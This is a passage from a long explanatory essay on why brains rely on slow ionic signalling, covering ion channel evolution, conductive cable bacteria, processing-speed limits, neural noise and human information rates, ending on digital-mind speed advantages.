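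where V₁/₂ is the voltage at which half the channels are open. With 12 charges, and while few channels are open, the number open grows by a factor of e for about every 2 millivolts. A rise of 5 millivolts opens about eleven times as many channels, whereas the same rise increases the transistor's current by only 22 per cent.

That is the best case. Once half the channels are open, the number can at most double. The sensors also move separately and in stages, so the response is usually less steep over the range in which neurons work. Hodgkin and Huxley estimated 6 charges for sodium and 4.5 for potassium from the steepness they could measure. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* says they regarded these as minimum values. Even these correspond to a factor of e for every 4 to 6 millivolts, which is at least four times as steep as the transistor.

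This sensitivity lets neurons compute with voltage changes of a few millivolts and spikes of only about 100 millivolts. The drawback is that the moving charges add capacitance to the membrane.

### Parts that build and adjust themselves

A cell's genes encode the subunits of its channels, and the subunits assemble without outside help. A potassium channel consists of four subunits, and humans have 40 genes for them. If any four could combine, there would be 123,410 possible mixtures, not counting different arrangements of the same four. Heiss and Flucher note that cells use far fewer. Even so, a neuron can change when its channels open, and how fast, by changing how much of each subunit it makes.

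Enzymes also adjust finished proteins, for example by attaching phosphate groups to them. At many synapses in the cortex and hippocampus, learning begins with changes like this and continues as the cell adds receptors to the membrane, which increases q. Meanwhile the cell breaks down old channels and receptors and makes new ones. A human neuron can work for eighty years or more, although most of its proteins last only days or weeks.

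## Why evolution kept ionic signalling

The ion channels that determine how fast neurons signal are older than neurons. Single-celled organisms already had them, so early animals could build nervous systems largely from inherited proteins. That explains why brains began with ionic signalling, but not why they still use it more than half a billion years later. Living cells may be unable to make anything electronic, or evolution may have had no path from axon to wire in which each small step was useful. A wire might also have been little better than an axon.

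### Channels before brains

Voltage-gated channels for sodium, potassium and calcium are all related. *Functional Characterization of Cnidarian HCN Channels Points to an Early Evolution* traces every kind found in animals, plants and other complex organisms to a common origin in prokaryotes, simple cells such as bacteria.

Organisms without nerves use these channels too. When *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, bumps into something, calcium flows in through its membrane and reverses the beat of its hairs, so it backs away. *Quantitative description of ion transport via plasma membrane of yeast* mentions a marine alga that fires spikes with sodium and calcium, and freshwater algae that fire them with calcium and chloride. It also mentions a bacterium with a sodium channel that may help drive the motor of its flagellum, the whip-like tail it swims with.

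Sodium channels seem to have evolved from calcium channels before nervous systems appeared. Biologists used to think that sodium channels and nervous systems appeared at about the same time. In 2011, Benjamin Liebeskind, David Hillis and Harold Zakon found a sodium channel gene in the genome of a choanoflagellate, one of the single-celled organisms most closely related to animals. The part of the channel's pore that selects ions was intermediate between those of calcium and sodium channels. They found similar genes in placozoans, tiny flat animals that have no neurons. *A governance of ion selectivity based on the occupancy of the “beacon”* traces this older channel type, Nav2, back to still more distant single-celled relatives. Nav1, the type that produces fast spikes in our own axons, probably evolved from Nav2.

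Potassium channels have a similar history. The Shaker family includes Kv1 and Kv3, the channels that keep the spikes of mossy fibres so short, and until recently it seemed to exist only in animals. In *A broad survey of choanoflagellates revises the evolutionary history* (2024), Jegla and colleagues report Shaker channels in some choanoflagellates. They put three of the genes from one species into frog eggs, which made the proteins. None of the three worked alone, but two of the pairings produced potassium currents that shut off quickly, much like a current that Kv1 channels produce in many animals. This is better evidence than a gene sequence because it shows that the proteins work as fast channels, but it does not show what they do for the choanoflagellate.

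Parts of the synapse are old too. Sponges have no nerves, but *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* points out that they have many of the proteins that other animals use on the receiving side of a synapse. Plants and yeast have some of the genes that neurons use to transport vesicles.

### One origin of neurons or two

Biologists disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice. The disagreement centres on comb jellies, transparent sea animals with a net of nerves. Some researchers think comb jellies split off from all other animals before sponges did. If so, either the first animals had neurons and sponges later lost them, or comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Others think sponges split off first, which makes a single origin easier to defend.

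*Eukaryotic Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels* favours separate evolution. Comb jellies lack both Nav1 channels and Cav2, the calcium channels that trigger transmitter release at other animals' synapses. However, their ancestors could have had these genes and lost them. Nematode worms, for example, have lost their voltage-gated sodium channels, and their neurons use calcium and potassium instead.

Liebeskind and colleagues later traced when each family of channel genes grew or shrank. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Ion Channel Bioinformatics*, they found that animals with nervous systems have broadly similar sets of channels but may have acquired them independently, through gene duplication in separate lineages.

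If neurons evolved once, all brains descend from a single trial. A second origin would be slightly better evidence in favour of ion channels, because both lineages would have arrived at ionic signalling, with somewhat different members of the same protein family. But both started with membranes that already contained channels and pumps, and neither had anything like a wire. A second origin would therefore show that ionic neurons evolve easily from that starting point, but it would be weak evidence about how they compare with a design built on something else.

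Once animals had neurons, they could not easily have given up the ion channels and pumps behind neural signalling, because the rest of the body relies on the same machinery. Hearts and other muscles fire using related channels. Gut cells use the sodium gradient to absorb sugar, cells around synapses use it to clear away transmitter, and the pumps that maintain it keep cells from swelling. A mutation that changed this shared machinery would do widespread damage, as a change to the genetic code would.

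This kind of lock-in explains why animals kept ion channels, but not why they never added a faster kind of signalling alongside them, even though several lineages added myelin.

### What evolution cannot build

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) assess whether a proposed enhancement of the human body is likely to work by asking why evolution has not already made it. Some of their answers concern restrictions on evolution itself, which they divide into fundamental inability, entrapment in a local optimum and evolutionary lag.

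Bostrom and Sandberg give diamond teeth and titanium bones as examples of things evolution is fundamentally unable to produce. Genes encode proteins, and proteins work in water with fairly weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy a cell gets from one ATP molecule. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but Bostrom and Sandberg write that there is no way to join these into continuous metal. They also think it unlikely that evolution could have produced high-performance silicon chips to help neurons compute.

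The human appendix may be trapped in a local optimum. Our ancestors would probably have been better off without it, but people with a smaller appendix get appendicitis more often, so evolution may be unable to eliminate it by gradually shrinking it.

Evolutionary lag means that an alternative has not had enough time to evolve. This is the least convincing explanation for ionic signalling, given how long animals have had nervous systems. However, lag overlaps with being stuck at a local optimum, since a trait can take a very long time to evolve if a lineage first has to escape from one.

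Bostrom and Sandberg caution that even if evolution was fundamentally unable to use one particular means, it might have achieved the same effect in another way, and then we still have to explain why it did not. A faster neuron, for example, would need a material that carries charge quickly, and perhaps a faster switch, but neither would have to be made of metal or silicon.

### Bacteria that grow their own wires

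Cable bacteria, discovered in 2012, carry electrons over centimetres. They live in mud, in chains that can be more than 10,000 cells long. Cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulphide and cells near the surface pass electrons to oxygen, so a current has to flow along the chain.

Electrons in other organisms rarely travel far. They usually jump between metal-containing groups in proteins, and each jump covers at most 1.4 nanometres. *Temperature-Dependent Characterization of Long-Range Conduction in Conductive Protein Fibers of Cable Bacteria* gives the usual length of a whole chain of jumps as at most 10 nanometres, which is a millionth of a centimetre. A few other bacteria carry electrons over micrometres.

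*A highly conductive fibre network enables centimetre-scale electron transport* reported the first direct measurements in 2019. Researchers attached electrodes to intact filaments up to 10.1 millimetres long and measured currents of nanoamperes. The filaments kept conducting in a vacuum, which showed that electrons rather than ions carried the current.

The current runs through fibres about 50 nanometres wide in the outer layers of the cells. A conducting structure shaped like a cartwheel links the fibres at each boundary between cells, so the current can bypass a broken one, according to *Comparative genomic analysis of nickel homeostasis in cable bacteria*.

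Pankratov, Hidalgo Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The organo-metal-like nature of long-range conduction in cable bacteria*, measured a median fibre conductivity of 27 siemens per centimetre, with a range from 2 to 564. Humidity and added ions made no difference. The fluid inside a squid's giant axon has a conductivity of about 0.03 siemens per centimetre, and copper about 600,000. A typical fibre therefore conducts nearly a thousand times as well as the inside of an axon, but copper conducts about 20,000 times better than the fibre.

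The fibres contain nickel. All other known metal-containing proteins that carry electrons use iron or copper, according to *Quantum-assisted electron transport in microbial protein wires across macroscopic distances* (2023). Filip Meysman and colleagues worked out how the nickel is arranged and described it first in a preprint, *A hierarchical nickel organic framework confers high conductivity over long distances*, and then in *Highly efficient long-range conduction through a biosynthetic nickel-organic framework* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Each fibre contains a bundle of intertwined ribbons made of stacked flat molecules, in which organic groups containing sulphur hold the nickel atoms in place.

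The Debrief's *Scientists Discover Bacteria Growing Microscopic “Electrical Wires” With Extraordinary Conductivity*, a news report on the *Nature Communications* paper, reports roughly 11 ribbons per fibre, each about 1.4 nanometres across. Together, the ribbons fill less than 1 per cent of the fibre's cross-section, so they must conduct far better than the fibre as a whole. The researchers estimate a single ribbon's conductivity at 150 to 15,000 siemens per centimetre, but they have not yet managed to attach electrodes to one.

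This discovery does not contradict Bostrom and Sandberg's claim about metal, because the nickel atoms sit in an organic framework and do not form a continuous piece of metal. But it shows that they were right to be cautious, since life can make a long electronic conductor by other means. A fundamental inability to make such conductors therefore cannot explain why neurons have no wires, unless animals lack some ability that bacteria have.

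Nobody knows yet how the electrons move along the ribbons. They may hop, with each electron settling on one molecule before it jumps to the next, or they may spread over several molecules at once. Russell, Zwijnenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Model structures and electron transfer properties of conductive nickel-organic nanoribbons*, calculated which of these to expect for different ways of stacking the molecules. Charge tends to spread out when

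$$H > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

where H is the strength of the electronic coupling between neighbouring molecules and λ is the energy it takes for the molecules to change shape around the charge. For an extra electron, λ came to 158 thousandths of an electronvolt, so the coupling has to exceed 79. In one stacking pattern, every pair of neighbours passed this test. In the most stable pattern, only one of the four kinds of pair did. The model left out the surrounding protein, which could favour either pattern, and the real stacking is unknown.

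In *Centimeter scale charge transport mechanisms in cablebacteria*, Beratan and Smith (2026) instead conclude that the electrons hop in many steps, helped by molecular vibrations. *Quantum-assisted electron transport* also argued for an unusual form of hopping, citing how conductivity changes with temperature.

How electrons move through the material would matter to anyone trying to copy it, but it makes little difference to whether the material would help a neuron, because the time a wire takes to charge depends on its resistance and capacitance.

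### A wire without a switch

A brain also needs switches, so that one signal can control another. In a neuron, ion channels do this job.

Researchers have tested whether cable bacteria can work as transistors. *Intrinsic electrical properties of cable bacteria reveal an Arrhenius temperature dependence* describes the set-up, in which a filament lies between two gold electrodes above a silicon gate. If the filament works as a transistor, changing the gate's voltage should change the current a lot. Russell and colleagues describe the fibres' response to a gate as weak or absent. Pankratov and colleagues compare the fibres to a semi-metal with a high density of charge carriers. That would explain the response, because a gate can add or remove only a limited number of carriers, too few to change the current much in such a material.

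No known organism pairs a long electronic conductor with an electronic switch. *MIT Engineers Create a Living Circuit Board From Bacteria* (Trafton, 2026) describes bacteria engineered to act as transistors, but these control the movement of small signalling molecules rather than electric current. The lack of a known electronic switch in nature doesn't prove that cells could never make one, since centimetre-long biological conductors were also unknown until 2012.

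Wires in a brain would also have to connect to some cells and not to others. In *Charge Injection and Interfiber Electrical Conduction in Cable Bacteria*, Tommasi, Gerzhik and colleagues (2026) tested whether current would pass between pairs of crossed filaments. Intact filaments passed no measurable current, probably because their outer layers insulated them. When the researchers stripped away the membranes and most of the cell, current did pass, but the junction was the main obstacle, and its resistance varied by several orders of magnitude from one pair to another.

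The insulation would help a neuron by preventing short circuits between neighbouring wires, but the neuron would still need a controlled way to get charge into and out of the wire. Cable bacteria use sulphide and oxygen for this, but their current runs steadily in one direction to feed the cells, whereas a nerve signal has to start and stop within milliseconds.

### A wire in place of an axon

A neuron might not need an electronic switch if it used a wire only to cover distance and kept ion channels at both ends. This case is hypothetical, since no organism makes such a wire.

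Suppose that a solid wire 1 micrometre wide, with the median conductivity of 27 siemens per centimetre, lies inside ordinary cell membrane. It would take about 400 cable bacteria fibres to fill that width. Suppose also that the voltage at one end changes instantly, and that no charge leaks out on the way. The formula for charging a stretch of axon applies here too, with R now standing for the resistivity of the wire. The far end reaches half its final voltage after about 0.38 of the charging time:

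$$t_{1/2} \approx 0.38\times\frac{4RC\,L^2}{d}$$

With R at 0.037 ohm-centimetres and C at 1 microfarad per square centimetre, the delay over 1 centimetre is about 0.6 milliseconds. The delay grows with the square of the length, so over 10 centimetres it is a hundred times as long. The table compares these delays with those of axons 1 micrometre wide, using the speeds of 0.47 and 4.3 metres per second from the fibre models described earlier.

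| | Delay over 1 cm | Delay over 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Wire in ordinary membrane | 0.6 ms | 56 ms |
| Bare axon | 21 ms | 213 ms |
| Myelinated axon | 2.3 ms | 23 ms |

The wire is about four times as fast as the myelinated axon over 1 centimetre and equally fast over about 4 centimetres, but it takes more than twice as long over 10 centimetres. Doubling the length quadruples the wire's delay but only doubles the axon's, because channels renew the spike along the way.

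Leakage would weaken the wire's signal over long distances. If the membrane had a fairly typical resistance of 10,000 ohms for a square centimetre, a steady 100 millivolts at one end would produce about 93 millivolts at the other end of a 1-centimetre wire, but only about 4 millivolts at the end of a 10-centimetre one. An axon delivers a full-sized spike over either distance.

So an animal that already had myelin could lose speed in its longest connections by switching to a bare wire, even though a myelinated wire would be faster than its axons. If the wire were 0.7 micrometres wide, with a sheath about 18 membranes thick, the whole fibre would still be 1 micrometre wide, and the delay over 10 centimetres would fall to about 5 milliseconds. A lineage can get stuck at a local optimum in this way, because the intermediate stage, a bare wire, is slower than the axon it would replace.

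The example depends heavily on the wire's conductivity, though. Pankratov and colleagues measured values from 2 to 564 siemens per centimetre. Above about 65, the wire without myelin would charge faster than the myelinated axon even over 10 centimetres. At 2, the wire would be slower even over 1 centimetre.

The comparison with a bare axon also creates a problem for this explanation. The first animals with nerves presumably had no myelin, and over a centimetre the wire would have been more than 30 times as fast as their axons. A working wire would probably have benefited these animals, so the main obstacle must have been evolving one.

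That seems plausible, because an animal would need enzymes to build the nickel molecules, proteins to stack them into continuous ribbons, and some way to exchange charge between the wire and the ions at each end. None of these would speed up a signal without the others. Cable bacteria could perhaps have evolved their wires gradually, since even a short one would let a cell reach sulphide or oxygen slightly further away. But a neuron would gain nothing from a short stretch of wire that charge could not enter.

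Oxygen might also be a difficulty, because the fibres lose conductivity rapidly in air. Tommasi and colleagues had to prepare theirs in an oxygen-free chamber. But brain tissue contains much less oxygen than air, and the bacteria keep one end of the chain in oxygen, so this does not necessarily rule out wires in animals.

For long conductors, entrapment is a better explanation than fundamental inability, though the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has shown which first steps were available to early animals or measured how harmful those steps would have been. Fundamental inability remains a plausible explanation for the absence of electronic switches and silicon chips.

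### Fox's ceiling

In *The Limits of Intelligence* (*Scientific American*, 2011), the science writer Douglas Fox argued that human intelligence may be close to the limit of what evolution can achieve with neurons. He considered several ways to improve a brain and found a physical obstacle to each. Energy, space and signal delay limit how large a brain can be and how thick its axons can be, while channel noise limits how thin the axons can be. Adding connections between neurons takes up space, which pushes the neurons further apart.

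Fox takes axons and ion channels as given, so the ceiling in this argument is the limit that physics sets on neurons. Physics allows much faster signalling in other materials. A signal in a copper cable travels tens of millions of times as fast as one in a typical axon of the human brain.

Fox's argument is compatible with phylogenetic lock-in, since a locked-in design can be at a local optimum. But it does count against the idea that evolution left large improvements to neurons within easy reach.

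Some of the obstacles also depend on how our ancestors lived. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. The width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have plenty of food, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so the limits on energy and head size are looser, but neurons have not changed.

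It is uncertain how much a larger brain would help. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans. This accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability and does not show that enlarging brains would make people more intelligent.

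## How slow, noisy neurons produce fast, reliable behaviour

People can recognise a face or understand a spoken word in about half a second, even though each of their neurons needs a few milliseconds to collect its input and fire. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out how few steps this allows. If one neuron takes 5 milliseconds to respond to another, a task that lasts half a second has room for

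$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms}} = 100$$

steps in a row. Adding neurons does not raise this number, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before.

*Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls this the hundred-step rule. The best AI programs of its day needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. The paper adds that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the time available, so most of what a brain knows must be stored in its connections.

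The rule limits serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, but not the total amount of work. If a billion neurons are active at once, 100 steps can contain 100 billion operations. A brain that has to answer quickly must therefore split the task into many pieces and work on them at the same time.

### Recognising an animal in 150 milliseconds

The best-known evidence that brains work this way comes from studies of vision. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds. Participants had to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. They were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

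Reaction times include the time to prepare and make a movement, so the researchers also recorded voltages from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the voltage over the front of the head began to differ between pictures with and without animals. The researchers concluded that the visual part of the task takes less than 150 milliseconds.

Judging by monkeys, cone cells take 35 to 60 of those milliseconds, leaving roughly 100 for all later processing. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage, the signal can pass through only 10 to 20 stages. The direct route from the eye to the part of the temporal lobe that recognises objects has about ten, so signals have little time to go back and forth between areas. A neuron firing at 100 spikes a second would also produce only about one spike before the next stage had to respond. Thorpe's group later simulated a network that could locate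 faces in photographs with one spike per neuron, so recognition is possible under these conditions, though brains may do it differently.

Practice does not seem to make the process faster. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on the same photographs for three weeks, but the participants still categorised completely new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones (*A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*). Recordings from monkeys also fit a short chain of stages. According to a review by VanRullen, neurons in the temporal lobe that respond selectively to particular objects start to respond within about 100 milliseconds.

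Photographs of animals might differ from the other photographs in some simple way, such as contrast, which a brain could pick up without recognising anything. In a later experiment, people looked towards the animal in as little as 120 milliseconds, and simple differences between the images could not account for these responses. But deciding whether a picture contains an animal is fairly easy. Counting the animals, or finding one that is mostly hidden, may well take more steps.

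### Averaging over many neurons

A brain that must act quickly has no time to average out the noise in a single neuron's firing. Suppose a neuron fires at random, 10 times a second on average. In 100 milliseconds it fires about one spike, with a standard deviation of one, so the count is a poor estimate of its true rate. A hundred such neurons together fire about 100 spikes in the same time, with a standard deviation of 10, so the error falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. A single neuron would need 10 seconds to fire as many spikes.

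As with ion channels, averaging over N independent neurons divides the noise by √N. A brain can therefore get a reliable signal in less time by using more neurons, which takes more space and energy.

Neurons that share inputs also share some of their noise, though, and averaging cannot remove what they have in common. If each neuron's noise has standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation of r, the noise in the average is

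$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,r}{N}}$$

As N grows, this falls towards σ√r but no further. In 1994, Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome measured r by recording from pairs of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex while repeatedly showing the animals the same stimuli. They found a seemingly small average of 0.12. The table gives noise as a percentage of a single neuron's noise.

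| Neurons averaged | Noise if independent | Noise if r = 0.01 | Noise if r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 35% |

With a noise correlation of 0.12 between neurons, averaging can reduce the noise at most about threefold, and averaging a hundred neurons achieves nearly all of that reduction. This may explain why monkeys are often not much better than single neurons in their brains at telling two stimuli apart.

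The limit depends strongly on r. In 2010, Alexander Ecker and colleagues found an average of only about 0.01 in another part of monkeys' visual cortex, which would allow averaging to reduce noise tenfold. Shared noise also does less harm when the brain compares two groups of neurons, such as one that responds most to leftward motion and one that responds most to rightward motion, because subtracting one group's activity from the other's cancels the noise they share. But an error that begins in the eye reaches every later neuron, so averaging in the cortex can't remove it.

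Channel noise is the easy kind to average out, because it should be nearly independent from one neuron to the next. An animal that can support the extra neurons can therefore make up for unreliable proteins quite well.

### Timing finer than a spike

Groups of neurons can also detect time differences much shorter than the millisecond that a spike lasts. Barn owls locate prey in the dark by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and they can use differences of about 10 microseconds, a hundredth of the duration of a spike.

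Fibres from the owl's ears fire at a particular point in the cycle of the sound wave. In the brainstem, fibres from the two sides run past a row of cells from opposite directions, and each cell fires most when spikes from both ears reach it together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so spikes from that ear travel further along the row before they meet those from the right. The position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the sound. Each cell receives input from many fibres, whose timing errors partly cancel.

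Slow conduction is useful here. At 4 metres per second, a spike travels 40 micrometres in 10 microseconds, so a short stretch of axon can compensate for the difference in when a sound reaches each ear. A copper cable would have to be 2 kilometres long to produce the same delay. This is much better evidence that a brain can benefit from slow axons than the suggestion that conduction delays help us tell "b" from "p".

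The glass knifefish is even more precise. When two fish produce electric fields at nearly the same frequency, they interfere with each other's sensing, so each shifts its frequency away from the other's. To choose the right direction, a fish compares the timing of the signal at different places on its skin. In 1985, Gary Rose and Walter Heiligenberg found that fish responded to timing changes as small as 400 nanoseconds (0.0004 milliseconds).

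No single receptor fibre is that precise, so the fish must combine many. If the timing of each spike varied by 30 microseconds, independently of the others, it would take about 5,600 spikes to reduce the error to 400 nanoseconds. A hundred fibres firing 400 times a second would supply them in 0.14 seconds. By this rough estimate, ordinary averaging could account for most of the fish's precision.

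Neither animal reacts in microseconds. An owl that can detect a 10-microsecond difference still needs roughly a tenth of a second to start turning its head. Combining neurons makes a measurement more precise but does not remove the delay at each stage.

### How much one neuron computes

The hundred-step rule counts each neuron as one step, but a neuron may do more in that step than add up its inputs. The dendrites of a cortical neuron have voltage-sensitive channels, including NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate but pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised. Several inputs that arrive together on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell.

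David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure this complexity in 2021 by finding out how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. They gave a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the rat cortex random input at more than a thousand synapses, then trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

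So one neuron can do something that a simple sum cannot. But the network imitated a simulation rather than a living cell, and training may not find the smallest network that would work. More importantly, a process can be hard to imitate without computing anything useful. For example, predicting how water splashes would also take a large network. To establish that brains exploit this complexity, researchers would have to show neurons using it to solve a particular problem.

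Human neurons may be more complex than those of rats. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that attributes human neurons' greater computing power to their sprawling branches and highly reactive synapses.

If neurons do use their dendrites this way, more work fits into each of the 100 steps. The number of steps stays the same, because the five to eight layers are part of the imitation and don't represent extra rounds of signalling between cells.

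### Where more neurons stop helping

Computer engineers have a formula for the limits of parallel hardware, which Gene Amdahl's argument of 1967 inspired. Suppose that a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence and that N processors can share the rest equally. Compared with one processor, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

If 1 per cent of a task is serial, 100 processors make it about 50 times as fast, 1,000 make it 91 times as fast, and a million make it almost 100 times as fast. No number of processors can exceed 100 times. If only a millionth of the task were serial, the speed-up still could not exceed a million, even with as many processors as the human cortex has neurons, roughly 19 billion.

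John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the parallel part is larger. This fits vision rather well, since a larger visual cortex can analyse a wider scene, or the same scene in more detail, without needing more time. But extra neurons do not speed up a problem in which every step depends on the last. That requires faster steps, and neurons cannot be made much faster.

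Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a discussion of Cannell's essay on brain efficiency that there might be a way to process images that uses far fewer operations in total but must do a thousand of them in sequence. He thinks evolution would not have found it because brains are too slow. At 5 milliseconds a step, each image would take 5 seconds, and an animal that took that long to notice a predator would be unlikely to survive.

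Byrnes gives the example of a computer calculating the sine of a number. If it has only two clock cycles, it needs an enormous table of precomputed answers. With ten cycles, it can first reduce the number to a smaller range and use a much smaller table, and with 200 it needs no table. Brains may similarly use large numbers of neurons and synapses for things that a faster machine could calculate as needed.

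Cannell replied that parallel designs with memory close to where it is used save energy on moving data, so they are often better even when they perform more operations. Selection could therefore favour them regardless of speed. Nobody in this exchange produced a serial method that beats the brain at vision, so the loss Byrnes described remains possible but unproven. Even that possibility means we cannot conclude that a task needs as much hardware as a brain devotes to it, because evolution could search only among shallow solutions.

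Animals can carry out long sequences of steps if they have time. *Portia* jumping spiders, which have tiny brains and narrow retinas, scan a scene piece by piece and can take a long time to plan a route to their prey. People carry out thousand-step procedures with pencil and paper, which takes 50 minutes at three seconds a step. The algorithms that brains can't run are those that need thousands of sequential steps and also have to finish quickly.

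### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour is much slower overall than the brain's hardware suggests. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from nearly a century of research and from competitive games, and found that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To calculate a rate, Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to the task. In typing, they count which key is pressed but not how hard. A fast typist produces about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit.

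| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 s | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |

The cube and card examples suggest that slow fingers are not the explanation, because only the time people spent looking was measured.

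Not every measurement is so close to 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure may be too high, because it includes some of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites the same 39 bits for the sounds of speech but only about 13 for the words. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated 3 to 4 bits a second in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. People pointing with a mouse managed about 5 to 6 in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. These rates vary more than tenfold, but all are tiny compared with what enters the eye. A cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input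 to behaviour at 100 million.

The ratio seems less mysterious because the bits measure output, and a low rate of output is compatible with a great deal of computation. In the animal task, each answer carries at most 1 bit, so one answer every 445 milliseconds gives at most about 2 bits a second, although much of the visual system has to work to produce each answer.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure ignores the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover when we trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

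Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, quantified the objection by estimating that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints can each be in 10 positions and are sampled 10 times a second. But this assumes that every joint moves independently and is equally likely to be in any position a tenth of a second later. Real joints move together and smoothly, so the true figure must be much lower. Much of the movement would also make no difference to whether the person stays upright.

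Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but thinks it measures only high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Practised motor programs, the spinal cord and the shape of the cube handle the grip, finger movements and corrections by touch that carry out each decision. Jiang also notes that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that never shows in behaviour. The cube and card results are some evidence, though not conclusive, against a much faster stream.

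### Slow parts or one thing at a time?

Noisy or weak neurons cannot explain why people produce only 10 bits of information a second. Zheng and Meister give about 2 bits per spike as typical, and they calculate that one cortical neuron firing a few times a second sends as much information as a whole person produces. At Lennie's lower estimate of 0.16 spikes a second, a neuron would send only about 0.3 bits a second. Even so, the 3 billion spikes that the cortex can sustain each second could carry up to 6 billion bits. Insect behaviour may also carry far less information than insect neurons do. When Zheng and Meister analysed how a tethered fly steers in response to a turning scene, they calculated a rate of 0.62 bits a second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about such motion.

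It helps to think of the output rate as a product:

$$\text{bits per second} = \text{tasks at once} \times \text{choices per second} \times \text{bits per choice}$$

A person who does one thing at a time and makes three choices a second, each among ten equally likely options, produces about 10 bits a second. Slow neurons help explain the rate of three choices a second, because each choice must pass through dozens of stages that take milliseconds each, but they do not explain why we do only one thing at a time.

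In experiments where two tasks come in quick succession, people delay the second until they have dealt with the first. Chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred lines at once would have a huge advantage. Djajapranata (2026), in *The Neuroscience of Multitasking*, describes new research suggesting that true multitasking is possible. Doing two things at once would only double the rate, a small change compared with a factor of 100 million.

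A shortage of neurons does not convincingly explain this bottleneck. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple decisions. Hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and finds food with fewer than 200,000 neurons, while the human prefrontal cortex has about a billion. Meister complains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that psychologists who speak of limited resources are "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is.

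Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit may go back to the first animals with brains, which had to steer a single body towards food. A body can go only one way at a time, so they had no need to work out several routes at once, and abstract thought may have inherited this organisation. Meister also suspects that many prefrontal neurons switch the brain rapidly between tasks, as when a driver attends to the road, the mirrors and the speedometer in turn. Both ideas are speculative. If the first is right, the one-track mind is also a case of lock-in, in the brain's wiring rather than its proteins.

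A brain with the same organisation but neurons ten times as fast might make ten times as many choices and so produce about 100 bits a second. Muscles would often fail to keep up, and an animal gains little by choosing movements faster than it can make them. Jiang cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscle speed determines the brain's pace. Mammals' muscle proteins are all much alike, and their brain rhythms have stayed nearly the same while brain volume grew several thousandfold. Faster neurons could still help with planning, for example by letting a chess player examine more moves before the clock ran out.

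## What silicon escapes, and how much faster that makes thought

Most neurons take several milliseconds to respond to their input, while a modern processor's clock ticks a few billion times a second. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists this difference in speed first among the hardware advantages of digital minds. He gives neurons a peak rate of 200 spikes a second and microprocessors a rate of 2 gigahertz (2 billion cycles a second), which is ten million times as fast. The passage, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, also compares axons, which carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, with optical links, which carry them at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times the axons' top speed.

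Bostrom concludes in this passage that a mind with fast serial processing could do some tasks much more efficiently, because many important algorithms cannot easily run in parallel. He does not claim here that a digital mind would think ten million times as fast.

### A thousand operations per spike

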